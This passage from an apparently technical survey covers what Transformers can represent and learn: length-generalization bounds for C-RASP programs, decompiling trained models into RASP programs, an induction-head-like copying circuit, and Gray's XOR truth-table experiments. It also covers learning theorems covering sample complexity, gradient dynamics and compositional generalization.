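Addition is an exception in the other direction. Models sometimes generalize on it even though no C-RASP program exists. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues cite experiments from 2021 in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on 15-digit sums, could not add 20-digit numbers. In the same experiments, training on 30 digits led to some success on 60. This is consistent with the theorem, because a solution can work at twice the training length and still fail at greater lengths.

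### No computable bound on the training length

The addition results also show how much the training length can matter. The theorem guarantees success beyond some length but gives no value for that length. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) argues that this is a serious gap. A 1967 result by E. Mark Gold implies that a learner can eventually identify the correct rule in almost any class by trying rules in order of complexity and choosing the first that fits. Such guarantees cover many tasks on which Transformers fail, so they are little help in predicting what happens in practice unless the required length is realistic.

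Chen, Ma and Li therefore ask what training length is enough to learn every rule up to a given complexity. For finite-state machines with c states, a length of 2c − 2 is enough, so a learner that searches through machines with up to 10 states needs strings of at most 18 symbols. They also found bounds for C-RASP programs of depth one and for a restricted class of depth-two programs. These bounds don't cover the bracket program, because the restricted class excludes its comparison with the constant 4.

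They also prove that a computable bound exists exactly when an algorithm can decide whether two programs accept the same strings. Given a bound, the algorithm can compare the two programs on every string up to that length. Conversely, given such an algorithm, one can compute the bound for programs up to a given size by finding every pair that differs, searching for the shortest string that one program accepts and the other rejects, and taking the greatest of these lengths.

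Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues show that no such algorithm exists for C-RASP, even at depth two. They use Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a method to decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Yuri Matiyasevich proved that no method can do this for all equations. The idea is to write a number as that many copies of a letter. An equation such as x + y = z is then a simple comparison of counts. Multiplication takes more work. The string for 2 × 3 = 6 is

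xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY

with two x's, three y's and six z's. At every y, the program checks that the number of z's minus the number of Z's equals the number of x's. At every Y, it checks that there are as many z's as Z's. Each block must therefore contain exactly two z's. The capital letters cancel the z's from earlier blocks, so the program never has to multiply. Further conditions keep the letters in the right order.

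Any polynomial equation can be broken into additions and multiplications, and one C-RASP program can check all of these steps in one long string. The program accepts some string exactly when the equation has a solution. An algorithm that could decide whether a C-RASP program accepts any string would therefore solve Hilbert's tenth problem, which is undecidable. No algorithm can decide whether two programs are equivalent either, because a program accepts nothing exactly when it is equivalent to one that always answers "no". The training length needed in the worst case thus grows faster than any computable function of the program's size.

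This holds for every learner, including gradient descent, because the proof assumes perfect training on all strings up to the chosen length. But it is a worst-case result, and some tasks may need only short strings.

A Transformer that rounds to a fixed number of bits everywhere, including inside attention, can count only up to some threshold, which makes it possible to bound the required length. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that this length is at most exponential in the model's size and precision, and that some cases need exponential length. For example, a one-layer model with 16 bits of precision can check whether a string contains at least 2¹⁶ (65,536) a's. No string with fewer a's distinguishes this model from one that always answers "no".

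| Class of rules | Training length that is enough |
|---|---|
| Finite-state machines with c states | 2c − 2 |
| C-RASP, depth one, constants up to T | proportional to T² |
| C-RASP, restricted depth two, K heads | a power of T that grows with K |
| C-RASP, depth two or more | no computable bound |
| Transformers with fixed precision throughout | exponential in size and precision |

### Parity with a limit on the number of 1s

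Parity has no C-RASP program, which fits the failures of trained models. But a C-RASP program can recognize strings that have an even number of 1s and no more than 2k of them, by checking whether the number of 1s is 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 2k. Such a program exists for every k, so the theorem predicts length generalization in every case. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models fail in practice even when the limit is as low as 50 ones.

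They argue that a program's size matters as well as its existence. The program for limited parity needs k + 1 separate comparisons, and they prove that no program for this task in the versions of C-RASP they study has a size proportional only to log k. By contrast, a program that checks for more than k ones only has to store k in binary. For k = 64, parity takes 65 comparisons, while the threshold task takes a single seven-digit binary number.

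Zetzsche and colleagues connect program size to the amount of data through compression. The string that distinguishes two programs may be very long, but it can be repetitive enough to have a short description, such as "a, a million times, then b". They prove that, for C-RASP programs of depth one or with only positive coefficients, any two programs that differ disagree on some string with a short description. The learner therefore needs to see only strings with short descriptions, and their number is at most exponential in the size of the program. As a rough illustration, 2 to the power of the program's size would be 128 examples for the threshold task and about 4 × 10¹⁹ for limited parity.

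In the experiments, a four-layer Transformer scored at least 93.8% on the threshold task at up to three times the training length, for every k tested from 2 to 64. The same architecture failed on limited parity at moderate values of k.

The results fit the explanation but do not confirm it, because the theorem gives only an upper limit on the data needed. It does not prove that limited parity requires exponentially many examples, and training might fail for other reasons, such as parity requiring sharp solutions. The theorem does not yet cover some simple languages, such as "ab" repeated any number of times, even though short training strings are enough to learn them.

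## Algorithms found inside trained Transformers

Most of the evidence so far about what trained models compute comes from their outputs, but several different programs could produce the same outputs. Researchers have to start from a trained model's weights to find out whether it contains anything like the constructions.

### Rewriting a trained model as a program

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) reverse the process of a compiler such as Tracr. They rewrite a trained Transformer as an equivalent program, then cut the program down until a person can read it. Their language, D-RASP, has the basic operations of RASP but averages with softmax, so it can represent ordinary attention exactly.

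The rewriting works because the residual stream is a sum, starting with a token embedding plus a position embedding. When a head in the first layer compares two positions, its score is the sum of four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each term is a table whose rows and columns stand for tokens or positions, not for the model's internal coordinates. The information the head copies also splits into a token part and a position part. Repeating this decomposition layer by layer gives a program with a separate variable for each route that information can take through the attention heads.

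Layer normalization is an obstacle because it divides each vector by its standard deviation, which depends on all the parts of the sum. The method assumes that replacing this divisor with a constant barely changes the model's output. If the replacement is exact, the program computes the same function as the model.

The number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues trained a one-layer model and a four-layer model, each with four heads, to find the most frequent letter in a string. The full program for the one-layer model has 56 lines, and the one for the four-layer model has 16,201,616. After pruning, both programs have three lines, which average the tokens to get each letter's share of the string, use the shares as scores for the possible answers, and apply softmax.

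The pruning puts a gate on every connection. Closing a gate replaces the information that passes through it with a learned constant. Training adjusts the gates to keep as few connections as possible while the output stays close to the original model's. Pruning starts with connections between whole heads and feed-forward layers and moves on to finer parts later, which avoids having to write out all 16 million lines.

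Finally, the method replaces the remaining tables with simple primitives where possible, such as "key equals query" or "key is one place before query". It does the same for feed-forward layers, with functions such as "keep only the largest entry". Primitives replaced 34% of the select operations and 19% of the feed-forward operations in the published programs. A person has to interpret the rest from the tables or from examples of inputs and outputs.

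An extraction counts as successful if the program agrees with the model on at least 90% of inputs. If an answer has several tokens, every token has to match. The program is compared with the model's answers rather than the correct ones, so a faithful program also has to reproduce the model's mistakes.

### The extracted copying program

One of the models copies a list in which no symbol occurs twice. It has two layers with one head each, and its program has two main steps:

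1. At every position, fetch the token one place to the left and call it "previous".
2. Find the position whose "previous" equals the current token, fetch the token stored there, and write it next.

With the list K D T, this gives:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | K | D | T | separator | K | D | T |
| Previous | | start | K | D | T | separator | K | D |
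| Written next | | | | | K | D | T | end |

At position 6 the current token is K. Position 3 stores K as its previous token, so the model copies D from there. At the separator, a special rule copies the first symbol of the list. After the last symbol there is nothing left to copy, so a constant bias toward the end marker determines the output.

Researchers call this two-step pattern an induction head, and they have found it in large language models too. The work on RASP-L had proposed the same program for this task. The first step does the same job as the previous-token head in the worked example of compilation, so the trained model and the hand-built solution are very similar here.

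For sorting, the trained model uses a different algorithm from the compiled program described earlier, which works out each token's target position. The trained model's single head attends to numbers slightly larger than the one it has just written, with most weight on the smallest of them, and a feed-forward layer keeps only the strongest candidate. Given 10 15 4 9, the model writes 4, then 9, then 10, then 15. When no larger number exists, the attention spreads out and the feed-forward layer produces the end marker.

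The model for brackets nested up to four deep uses an algorithm similar to the C-RASP program in the previous section, but shorter. Its attention averages over all the tokens so far, which gives the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start token. A feed-forward layer then allows another opening bracket only if the opening brackets outnumber the closing ones by less than four times the number of start tokens. Since there is exactly one start token, its share works as a unit for counting, as it does in Tracr. The C-RASP program also has to track whether the string broke a rule earlier, but this model didn't need that step because it was trained only on valid strings.

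### Which models could be decompiled

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues trained models on 11 algorithmic tasks with inputs of up to 50 tokens, and required the decompiled programs to match the models on inputs of up to 150. On eight tasks, at least one model generalized to the longer inputs, and they could decompile a model for each. On the other three (parity, addition and copying with repeats), no model generalized and decompilation failed.

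Individual models for the same task also followed this pattern. Three models copied a list backwards perfectly at the training lengths. Two of them, one with two layers and one with four, generalized and could be decompiled. The third, which also had two layers, scored 0% on the longest inputs and could not be decompiled.

The results were more mixed for 17 regular languages. Models generalized on 14 of them, and decompilation succeeded for nine of those 14. It also failed for the three languages where models did not generalize.

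These are results for selected models. For each task, the main model was the one that generalized best among 108 combinations of settings. A further experiment gives a better idea of ordinary training. It took one combination for each of the eight algorithmic tasks and trained it ten times from different random weights:

| Task | Runs that generalized | Runs decompiled |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 10 |
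| Most frequent bit | 10 | 10 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 |
| Copying, no repeated symbols | 7 | 7 |
| Copying backwards, no repeated symbols | 8 | 9 |
| Copying, no repeated pairs | 10 | 7 |
| Three interleaved strings, most frequent bit of each | 0 | 2 |
| Counting from one number to another | 1 | 1 |

Both columns add up to 56 of 80 models, but not the same 56. At least three models could be decompiled but did not generalize, and at least three generalized but could not be decompiled. Generalization and decompilability are therefore strongly but not perfectly linked. The extracted programs were fairly stable. All ten models for the most-frequent-letter task gave the same program, even though pruning had left seven different sets of connections.

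The 90% standard also leaves room for error. Two of the published programs agree with their models on only 80% and 86% of inputs once the primitives are in place. Pruning is a search for a part of the network that is enough to reproduce the output, so the removed parts may still have affected the original model's computation.

### What a failed extraction means

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues argue that we should not expect to decompile a model that does not generalize, because it probably has no short program to find. But decompilation also failed for five models that did generalize, so failed decompilation alone can't show that a model lacks a simple algorithm.

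In all five cases, the model relied on layer normalization in a way that a constant could not replace. One of these models recognizes brackets nested up to three deep. Its accuracy was perfect at every length tested, and the method worked for depths of two, four and twelve, so this failure probably has more to do with the method than with the task. Another model recognizes strings in which the last symbol other than 2 is a 0. No C-RASP program exists for that language, so the theory predicts this failure. The model still scored 100% up to length 150, perhaps because the test strings were not especially hard.

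A more informative test used six models that were nearly perfect on training lengths but poor on long inputs. They might have been hard to decompile only because the method also had to match their erratic behaviour on long inputs. When the comparison was limited to inputs of up to 50 tokens, three of the six could be decompiled. The other three still could not, although they gave the right answers at those lengths. Some models therefore seem to solve a task in ways too complex for this method to decompile, while others seem to follow a compact program up to the training length and depart from it on longer inputs.

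All these models are small, with at most four layers, and each learned a single task. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a short program, but suggest that parts of one might.

### A circuit that applies new functions

None of the decompiled tasks asks a model to combine known parts in the way that SCAN does. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, examined a model trained on a task that does. Each prompt defines a few symbols and gives examples of functions, and the definitions change from one prompt to the next. A prompt might contain:

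- A = red, B = blue, D = pink
- B S D = pink blue pink
- the question A S B

The answer is "blue red blue", because S outputs its second argument, then its first, then its second again. The model is an encoder-decoder with two layers in each half. After training on 10,000 prompts, it answered 94% of 2,000 new prompts correctly. The test prompts could reuse single definitions from training, but never a whole set, so the model could not succeed by recalling answers.

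By disabling attention heads and measuring how the later heads changed, Tang and colleagues traced the answer back to a three-step method:

1. Turn the example into a pattern of positions. Pink belongs to D, the third symbol in "B S D", and blue belongs to B, the first. The pattern is third, first, third.
2. Attach the same positions to the new arguments. In "A S B", red is first and blue is third.
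3. Read out the colours in the order of the pattern: blue, red, blue.

Different heads carry out different steps. In the encoder, one group labels the colours in the example with the positions of their letters, and another labels the colours in the definitions with the positions of their letters in the question. In the decoder, one head moves through the example's output and picks up the label "third". The last head then finds the colour with the same label and copies it to the output. This lookup works by matching positions, as the SCAN parser does when it reads its stack.

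Swapping the position labels of A and B made the last head attend to blue instead of red, as it should if this account is right. Shuffling the labels at random did not have that effect. The swap affected the answers less, lowering accuracy only from 94% to 76%. Other heads do similar work, and removing any single head made little difference. The circuit is therefore part of how the model works, but not all of it. A second model with three layers in each half, trained on functions with up to five arguments, developed nearly the same set of heads.

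The method works for functions that the model has never seen, because it only moves positions around. But accuracy drops to chance if the function symbol comes first, as in "S A B". In training, the symbol of a two-argument function was always in the middle, so the model was never trained to handle it anywhere else. A program written by hand for this task might well have the same limitation.

### Recovering a row that training never supervises

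Looking inside a model shows what one training run produced. A training run can also be an existence proof. If a randomly initialized model learns to compute a function, then weights that compute it exist and training can reach them. Gray uses this kind of proof to ask whether a Transformer can fill in a missing row of a truth table.

The task is to predict how a row of 101 cells changes over time. Each cell holds 0 or 1, and its next value is the XOR of its own value and those of its two neighbours. One of the eight possible patterns is withheld, so training ignores the model's prediction wherever that pattern occurs. As in the truth-table example at the start, two rules fit a single step. But the model has to predict four steps in a row, using its own predictions as the input for the next step.

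Suppose the withheld pattern is 111, whose correct output is 1, and the model predicts 0. In a row of seven cells whose ends are joined, this happens:

| | Correct | With the error |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 |
| Step 1 | 0 1 0 **1** 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 **0** 0 1 0 |
| Step 2 | 1 1 **0 1 0** 1 1 | 1 1 **1 0 1** 1 1 |

Training does not penalize the wrong cell in step 1. By step 2 the error has spread to three cells, and training penalizes all three because none has 111 above it in the correct row. A separate calculation confirmed that one step gives no information about the withheld outputs, while two steps determine them. The training data therefore identify the right rule, even though they never directly give the model the output for the missing row.

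### Why similar examples give the wrong answer

Gray chose XOR because it defeats any method that predicts an output from similar examples. Of the seven visible patterns, the three that differ from 111 in one bit (110, 101 and 011) have the opposite output, the three that differ in two bits have the same output, and 000 has the opposite one. If patterns at distance 1, 2 and 3 get voting weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, the net vote for the right answer is

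−3w₁ + 3w₂ − w₃.

A method based on similarity gives closer patterns at least as much weight as distant ones, so w₁ is no smaller than w₂ and the total can't be positive. Similar proofs cover several standard methods, including decision trees. For example, a tree that groups the patterns starting with 1 puts the withheld 111 with 100, 110 and 101, and two of those three have the wrong output. The model's embeddings don't help either, because they preserve the same distances between patterns for any fixed position in the row, so the answer can only emerge in the later layers.

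### Some runs succeed, and some settings succeed reliably

The Transformers had two layers. A run on the three-cell XOR rule counted as a success if the model got at least 70% of the withheld cases right.

| Rule | Withheld patterns | Training | Successful runs | Average accuracy on withheld patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of three cells | 1 of 8 | 50 passes through the data | 8 of 80 | 10.6% |
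| XOR, without the two patterns that sometimes succeeded above | 1 of 8 | 220 passes | 47 of 60 | 71.5% |
| Wider rule on five cells | 8 of 32 | 50 passes | 10 of 10 | 96.7% |
| The same | 8 of 32 | predictions rounded between steps | 1 of 10 | 65.5% |
| The same | 8 of 32 | one step only | 0 of 10 | 63.1% |

Always guessing the more common output scores 62.5% on the wider rule, so models trained on one step learned essentially nothing about the withheld patterns. In the successful setting, each step passes on probabilities instead of rounded values, which lets the training signal flow back through all four steps. With rounding, 10 of 60 runs on another three-cell rule still succeeded on patterns for which a vote of the nearest neighbours gives the wrong answer.

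Success on XOR also depended on which pattern was missing. With longer training, the model succeeded in all ten runs for four of the missing patterns, but in only three when 000 was missing and four when 111 was. Gray reports that for two of the eight patterns, the model sometimes settles on a consistent alternative rule. This seems to conflict with the calculation that two steps determine the answer, but that calculation used exact bits, and a model that passes on probabilities might have more freedom.

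Training on the wider rule succeeded reliably because 24 of its 32 patterns remained in the training data, compared with seven for XOR. Every run succeeded with 14 patterns withheld, but none did with 16. The proof that similarity must fail does not cover this rule, so the most reliable result is for a rule on which similarity might help. On pure XOR, where similarity provably can't help, most runs failed at first, and about a fifth of the longer runs still failed.

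In two XOR models with perfect accuracy, information about the neighbouring cells became partly readable after the first layer, and the XOR itself only after the second. This suggests that the trained models split the computation into steps similar to those in Gray's hand-built layer, but spread them over two layers. Gray also fitted a polynomial to the models' answers and found the terms that XOR requires. Because a polynomial in three bits can match any truth table exactly, the fit confirms which function the models compute but doesn't show how they compute it.

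Gray concludes that the experiment refutes the strongest form of the view that Transformers can only interpolate between training examples. One successful run is enough to refute it if interpolation is meant in the sense of the proofs. The result doesn't show that the architecture is special, since a small convolutional network, which looks only at nearby cells, reached 100% on the wider rule. The phrase "rules they've never seen" in the title overstates the result, because the models saw most of the rule directly and the consequences of the rest. Gray also suggests that language models might start to infer unseen rules once they are competent enough in a subject, because accuracy on the missing XOR row stayed near zero until accuracy on the visible ones passed about 85%. The paper doesn't test this on a language model.

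### Chains of operators

Gray's second task is closer to the usual meaning of compositional generalization. The model reads five numbers, such as 9, 3, 6, 14 and 5. The first four come from a hidden calculation with two operators, here (9 XOR 3) OR 6 = 14, where the operators act on the numbers' binary digits. The model has to identify both operators and apply them again with the fifth number in place of the third, writing 9 XOR 3 = 10 and then 10 OR 5 = 15. The seven operators form 49 ordered pairs. Training leaves out one pair but includes each of its operators in other pairs.

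Accuracy on the withheld pair averaged 41.8% across all 49 choices of pair and ranged from 9.2% to 73.2%, compared with 88–94% on pairs that occurred in training. The best similarity-based method averaged 4.3%. In tests on four pairs, accuracy fell by 21 to 44 percentage points when the model wrote only the names of the operators, without the intermediate results. Ramesh and colleagues had similarly found in 2023 that small Transformers generalized better to new compositions of functions if they wrote out the intermediate results.

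These models clearly learned something they could recombine, but most of their errors on withheld pairs come from the solution that training produced, not from information missing in the data. Gray also tested a program that estimates each operator's table from the training examples and then tries every pair. On the seven withheld pairs for which the paper lists the program's results, it scored at least 99.2%, while the Transformer scored between 11.6% and 73.2%. The program has the structure of the task built in, whereas the Transformer had to discover it.

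## From a construction to a guarantee about training

A construction specifies one set of weights. A theorem about learning must specify where the training examples come from and how the learner chooses its weights, then show that the chosen weights compute the function. The theorems below either assume a learner unlike the ones people use or analyse realistic training in a very simple setting.

### Guessing weights until they fit

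Rizvi-Martel and colleagues turn a program in C-RASP, a language of counts and comparisons, into a bound on the number of training examples. They call the hand-built network for the program the teacher and a larger network the student. Their learner, which doesn't use gradients, draws every weight of the student at random from a list of Q values and redraws them all until the student fits all the training examples.

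We can embed the small teacher in the larger student by copying the teacher's weights into one corner of each of the student's weight matrices. We then set to zero any weight through which the student's other coordinates could affect the teacher's. The student's extra layers only have to avoid writing to the teacher's coordinates. The remaining weights can take any value. If this fixes M weights, a random draw sets them all correctly with probability Q^(−M). Other settings of the weights may compute the same function, so the probability p of drawing a correct network is at least Q^(−M).

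The number of examples follows in three steps:

1. A network that is wrong on more than a share ε of inputs fits N random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^N, which is less than e^(−εN).
2. The learner needs at most 1/p draws on average, because by then it will have drawn a correct network if nothing else has fitted the data first.
3. The chance that a bad network fits the data within that many draws is roughly e^(−εN)/p. To keep it below δ, N must be about (ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ))/ε.

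With exact constants, the condition is

N ≥ (M ln Q + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε.

### The bound for matched brackets

The program for balanced brackets with unlimited nesting has n = 7 operations and m = 9 variables. The teacher's width is w = 2m + c, where Rizvi-Martel and colleagues leave the constant c unspecified. If c = 2, the width is 20. Suppose the student has L = 8 layers, width d = 64, one head per layer and Q = 256 possible values for each weight (8 bits).

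| Weights that must take particular values | Formula | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Unused coordinates of embeddings and biases | (1 + 2n)(d − w) | 660 |
| The seven layers that run the program | n(w² + 5wd + 2w) | 47,880 |
| The spare layer | (L − n) · w · (2d + 1) | 2,580 |
| Total, M | | 51,120 |

For an error of at most 5% with a failure probability of 10%, the condition becomes (51,120 × 5.545 + 9)/0.05, or about 5.7 million examples.

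The construction does improve the bound. This student has about 198,000 weights, and the standard argument, which counts all of them, gives a bound of about 22 million examples. The improvement grows with the width d, because M is proportional to d and the total number of weights is proportional to d². At width 1,024, the bound with the construction is about 65 times smaller than the standard one. More compact constructions also give better bounds. The calculation uses one teacher layer per operation, but the program nests its counts only two deep. If a two-layer teacher of the same width exists, 3.3 million examples are enough.

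But the bound of 5.7 million examples is very loose in practice. In the experiments on C-RASP, small Transformers learned many regular languages from 10,000 strings each. There are only about 4.2 million bracket strings of up to 21 symbols, so for inputs that short, the bound requires more examples than there are strings.

The learner's running time is a bigger problem. The bound on the average number of draws is 256^51,120, or about 10^123,000, so nobody could run this procedure. In effect, the theorem is about how common good weights are among all the weights that fit the data. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that how common they are explains much of why trained networks generalize, but note that nobody has tested this on length generalization in Transformers.

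The guarantee also assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples. A network can meet the 5% target and still fail on every longer string, or on every new combination of parts, so the guarantee covers ordinary generalization but not compositional generalization.

### Why the output layer has to learn first

Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, study gradient descent itself, on a much simpler task. A model has to decide whether a string contains a certain symbol s, and it has to work out from labelled examples which of d symbols s is. The model has one attention head and no position encodings. If symbol i receives a share γᵢ of the attention and has output weight βᵢ, the output is

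Σᵢ βᵢγᵢ − 1,

and a positive number means "yes". A construction is easy. Set β to 2 for s and 0 for every other symbol, and make the head attend to s whenever it is present. The output is then very close to 1 if the string contains s and exactly −1 if it doesn't.

Training cannot start with the attention weights. Moving a little attention from symbol i to symbol j changes the output in proportion to βⱼ − βᵢ, the difference between their output weights. If all the output weights start equal, moving attention doesn't change the output, so the gradient for the attention weights is zero. If they start random, the gradient depends largely on those random values. Han and Ghoshdastidar prove that, for any step size and any starting output weights, there is at least one choice of s for which a single attention step from uniform attention leaves a substantial error, even if the output layer is then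 trained perfectly.

The output layer can start learning because s is unusually common in the "yes" strings. Suppose half the strings contain s and all the weights start at zero. The model then outputs −1 for every string, so only the "yes" strings produce an error. The first gradient step raises each weight βᵢ in proportion to the average share of symbol i in those strings. Every occurrence of s is in a "yes" string, compared with about half the occurrences of any other symbol, so the weight for s becomes about twice as large as the others. Shifting attention towards s would now reduce the error.

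Han and Ghoshdastidar prove that three phases are enough: one step on the output layer, one large step on the attention weights, then further training of the output layer. This reaches any desired accuracy on strings of unlimited length. For a fixed error, the number of examples needed grows at most in proportion to d ln d. They also tested several schedules with 50 symbols, with these average accuracies on new strings:

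| Training schedule | Contains s | Contains either of two symbols | Contains both of two symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both layers together | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Attention only | 50% | 50% | 94% |
| Output layer only | 86% | 85% | 75% |
| Attention, then output | 76% | 75% | 91% |
| Output, attention, output | 100% | 100% | 93% |

The last task is an exception. It needs more than one head, and the models for it had four. Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that with several heads and random output weights, some heads favour the right symbol by chance, so their attention gets a useful gradient immediately. The order of learning may therefore matter most in small models.

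Ordinary training, which updates both layers together, followed the same order on the first task. The output weights separated early, while attention began to move at about step 31 and was nearly complete by step 127. The theorem doesn't cover joint training. It also assumes that the query and key matrices are merged into a single vector, that training starts from zero weights, and that the last phase uses new examples. Within these limits, it proves that gradient descent reaches essentially the weights a person would choose, a question most constructions leave open. As in the chained-lookup task, one part of the network has to become informative before another part gets a signal.

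### A trivial language that becomes hard to learn

Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, describe a case where the learning signal shrinks in a different part of the network. Each sequence in their artificial language, SpamLang, is a single token repeated, so after seeing the first token, a model only has to keep copying it.

For a vocabulary of any size V, some setting of a Transformer's weights does this almost perfectly, even if the final hidden vector has only two coordinates. For example, the tokens' output vectors can lie around a circle, with the hidden vector pointing along the current token's vector. With 131,072 tokens, neighbours on the circle would be so close that the hidden vector would need a length in the billions. But the models that Godey and Artzi trained had 576 coordinates, enough to keep the tokens' vectors well apart with numbers of ordinary size.

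The models had 106 million parameters, not counting embeddings, and were trained on 41 million tokens of SpamLang. Training became harder as the vocabulary grew from 1,024 tokens to 131,072. At the largest size, the models did not converge properly at any learning rate tried, and they often failed to repeat the token they had just seen.

Godey and Artzi attribute this to the output layer. At each position, training computes an error for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary, but the output matrix compresses these errors into 576 numbers before they reach the earlier layers. In five families of pretrained language models, this compression removed 95–99% of the gradient's size. What remains is the correct gradient for the hidden vector. But changing 576 numbers can't adjust 131,072 scores independently, so each training step reduces the error much less than a direct change to the scores would.

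The experiment doesn't fully separate this explanation from a shortage of data. Because the total number of tokens is fixed, each token appears about 40,000 times in the smallest vocabulary and only about 300 times in the largest. The copying rule stays the same, but the model has to learn vectors for every token.

A second experiment kept the data and vocabulary fixed. It compared eight language models of about 2 billion parameters, with identical Transformer layers but output bottlenecks ranging from 32 to 4,096 dimensions. The model with the widest bottleneck reached the narrowest model's final loss with about one sixteenth of the training tokens. But a narrow bottleneck also limits which probabilities a model can express, so this comparison doesn't separate expressivity from learnability. SpamLang is cleaner evidence that training can fail to find a solution that exists.

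### Adding up familiar parts

None of these results predicts what a network does with a combination that never occurs in its training distribution. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, predict this for kernel models, which compute fixed features of the input and learn only the weights that combine them. Neural networks behave approximately like kernel models if they are very wide or start with large weights.

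The theory assumes that the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many components they share. A red circle is then as similar to a blue circle as it is to a red square. Under this assumption, Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that the model's answer for a new input is a sum, with one value for each component or combination of components that it shares with some training input. They call this conjunction-wise additivity. For inputs with two components, a new pair gets

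f(a, b) = f₁(a) + f₂(b).

The model can still fit any training data, because a pair it has seen also gets a value of its own.

This rules out some simple tasks. One example is the XOR of two bits with 11 withheld and the answers 1 and 0 coded as +1 and −1. If the model fits the other three rows only by adding a separate value for each bit, its output for 11 is f(0,1) + f(1,0) − f(0,0) = 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, but the correct answer is −1. Ma and colleagues' standard Transformers also scored 0% on a withheld row of two-bit XOR.

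Equivalence is impossible for the same reason. Suppose that A and C belong to one group and D and F to another, and that a model has to judge four new pairs. Additivity implies

f(A, C) + f(D, F) = f(A, F) + f(D, C).

Both pairs on the left are equivalent, so their values should both be positive. Neither pair on the right is equivalent, so their values should both be negative. No choice of values satisfies both conditions. The model therefore cannot infer A = C from A = B and B = C. It can infer A > C from A > B and B > C, because it can give each item a rank and subtract the ranks, which is a sum.

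Even when a task is additive, the model can get it wrong in two ways. One is a memorization leak, in which the model credits part of an answer to the particular pair instead of its components. Suppose each symbol has a hidden value from −4 to 4 and the model has to add two of them. If every training pair includes one of p symbols, and certain averages are zero, the model multiplies the correct answer for a new pair by

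pS / (1 + (p − 2)S),

where S is the share of the model's features that encodes each single component. If S is 0.4, the two components take up 0.8 and the remaining 0.2 encodes the pair. With p = 1 the factor is 2/3, so the model answers 4 for 3 + 3. With p = 3 it answers about 5.1.

The other problem is a shortcut bias. In one task, a context signal determines which of two features gives the answer. In the hardest version, the context alone predicts two thirds of the training answers. Many kernel models relied on the context and got every new combination wrong, although an additive solution existed.

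Lippl and Stachenfeld then trained convolutional networks, residual networks and Vision Transformers on image versions of these tasks. The networks' sums were too small by a roughly constant factor, and larger training sets reduced the error, as the theory predicts. On the hardest context task, the networks did worse than chance.

The theory explains these failures well, but it describes learners whose features stay fixed. Training can change a network's features, so the theory does not limit what Transformers can learn. Gray's successful runs on three-cell XOR are an example, although those models had to predict several steps ahead. Lippl and Stachenfeld did not test sequences of varying length or large language models.

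### Building the right structure into the network

In *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks*, Yuanpeng Li gives conditions under which a network generalizes to new combinations. The network must compute the answer through the same arrangement of steps as the task (structural alignment). On the training data, the network's intermediate values must also correspond one-to-one with the task's intermediate values.

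Li's example is a three-bit XOR with two rows withheld:

| | Inputs x₁x₂x₃ and correct answers |
|---|---|
| Training | 000 → 0, 010 → 1, 001 → 1, 011 → 0, 101 → 0, 111 → 1 |
| Test | 100 → 1, 110 → 0 |

The network first computes an intermediate value h from x₁ and x₂, then combines h with x₃. The four training rows that end in 1 have the same x₃, so only h can account for their different answers. Therefore h must separate the pairs 00 and 11 (answer 1) from 01 and 10 (answer 0). If h can take only two values, 00 and 11 must share one, and 01 and 10 the other. The network then correctly answers 1 for 100, as it does for 010, and 0 for 110, as it does for 000.

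If h could take four values, the network might never have been trained on the value for 10 together with x₃ = 0, so its answer could be anything. To prevent this, Li adds noise to the intermediate values and penalizes large ones, which pushes the network to use as few distinct values as possible. Over 25 runs, this network scored 100% on the test rows. Accuracy fell to 0% without the noise and penalty, and with an ordinary network that received all three bits at once. It also fell to 0% when the training data lacked 001 and 011, because the rule "copy x₂" fits all the remaining rows.

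The proof of sufficiency goes through the network one step at a time. Each step receives only inputs it handled in training, so its output is correct, and the next step therefore gets correct inputs. Li uses similar reasoning to explain why CGPS does well on the "jump" split of SCAN. Compressing that network's codes for grammatical role as far as the training data allow gives all the action words the same code, so the attention pattern for "run twice" also works for "jump twice".

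According to the theorem, the conditions are both necessary and sufficient, but the necessity claim is much weaker than it sounds. It assumes that a model "provably" generalizes only if the test inputs to every step occurred in training, or an equivalent condition holds. The proof then uses the model's own computation as the reference structure, so the model matches it automatically. A network without the intended structure may still generalize, and Li says that guaranteed failure cannot be proved.

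The sufficiency half is more useful, but it requires someone to know the task's structure and build it in. It also assumes that training fits the data and compresses the intermediate values fully, without proving that gradient descent does either.

### More modules, more tasks and larger networks

In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) ask whether ordinary networks can generalize compositionally without built-in structure. They combine an existence proof with training on the same kind of task, and mostly use multilayer perceptrons, which consist only of feed-forward layers.

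Each task combines up to K of M modules. A module is a matrix of weights. The selected matrices, each multiplied by its strength, add up to the first layer of a small network that defines the task. The trained network receives an input and a description of the task, and must produce the small network's output. The number of tasks grows very quickly. With 16 modules and six possible strengths for each, about 121,000 tasks use exactly three modules.

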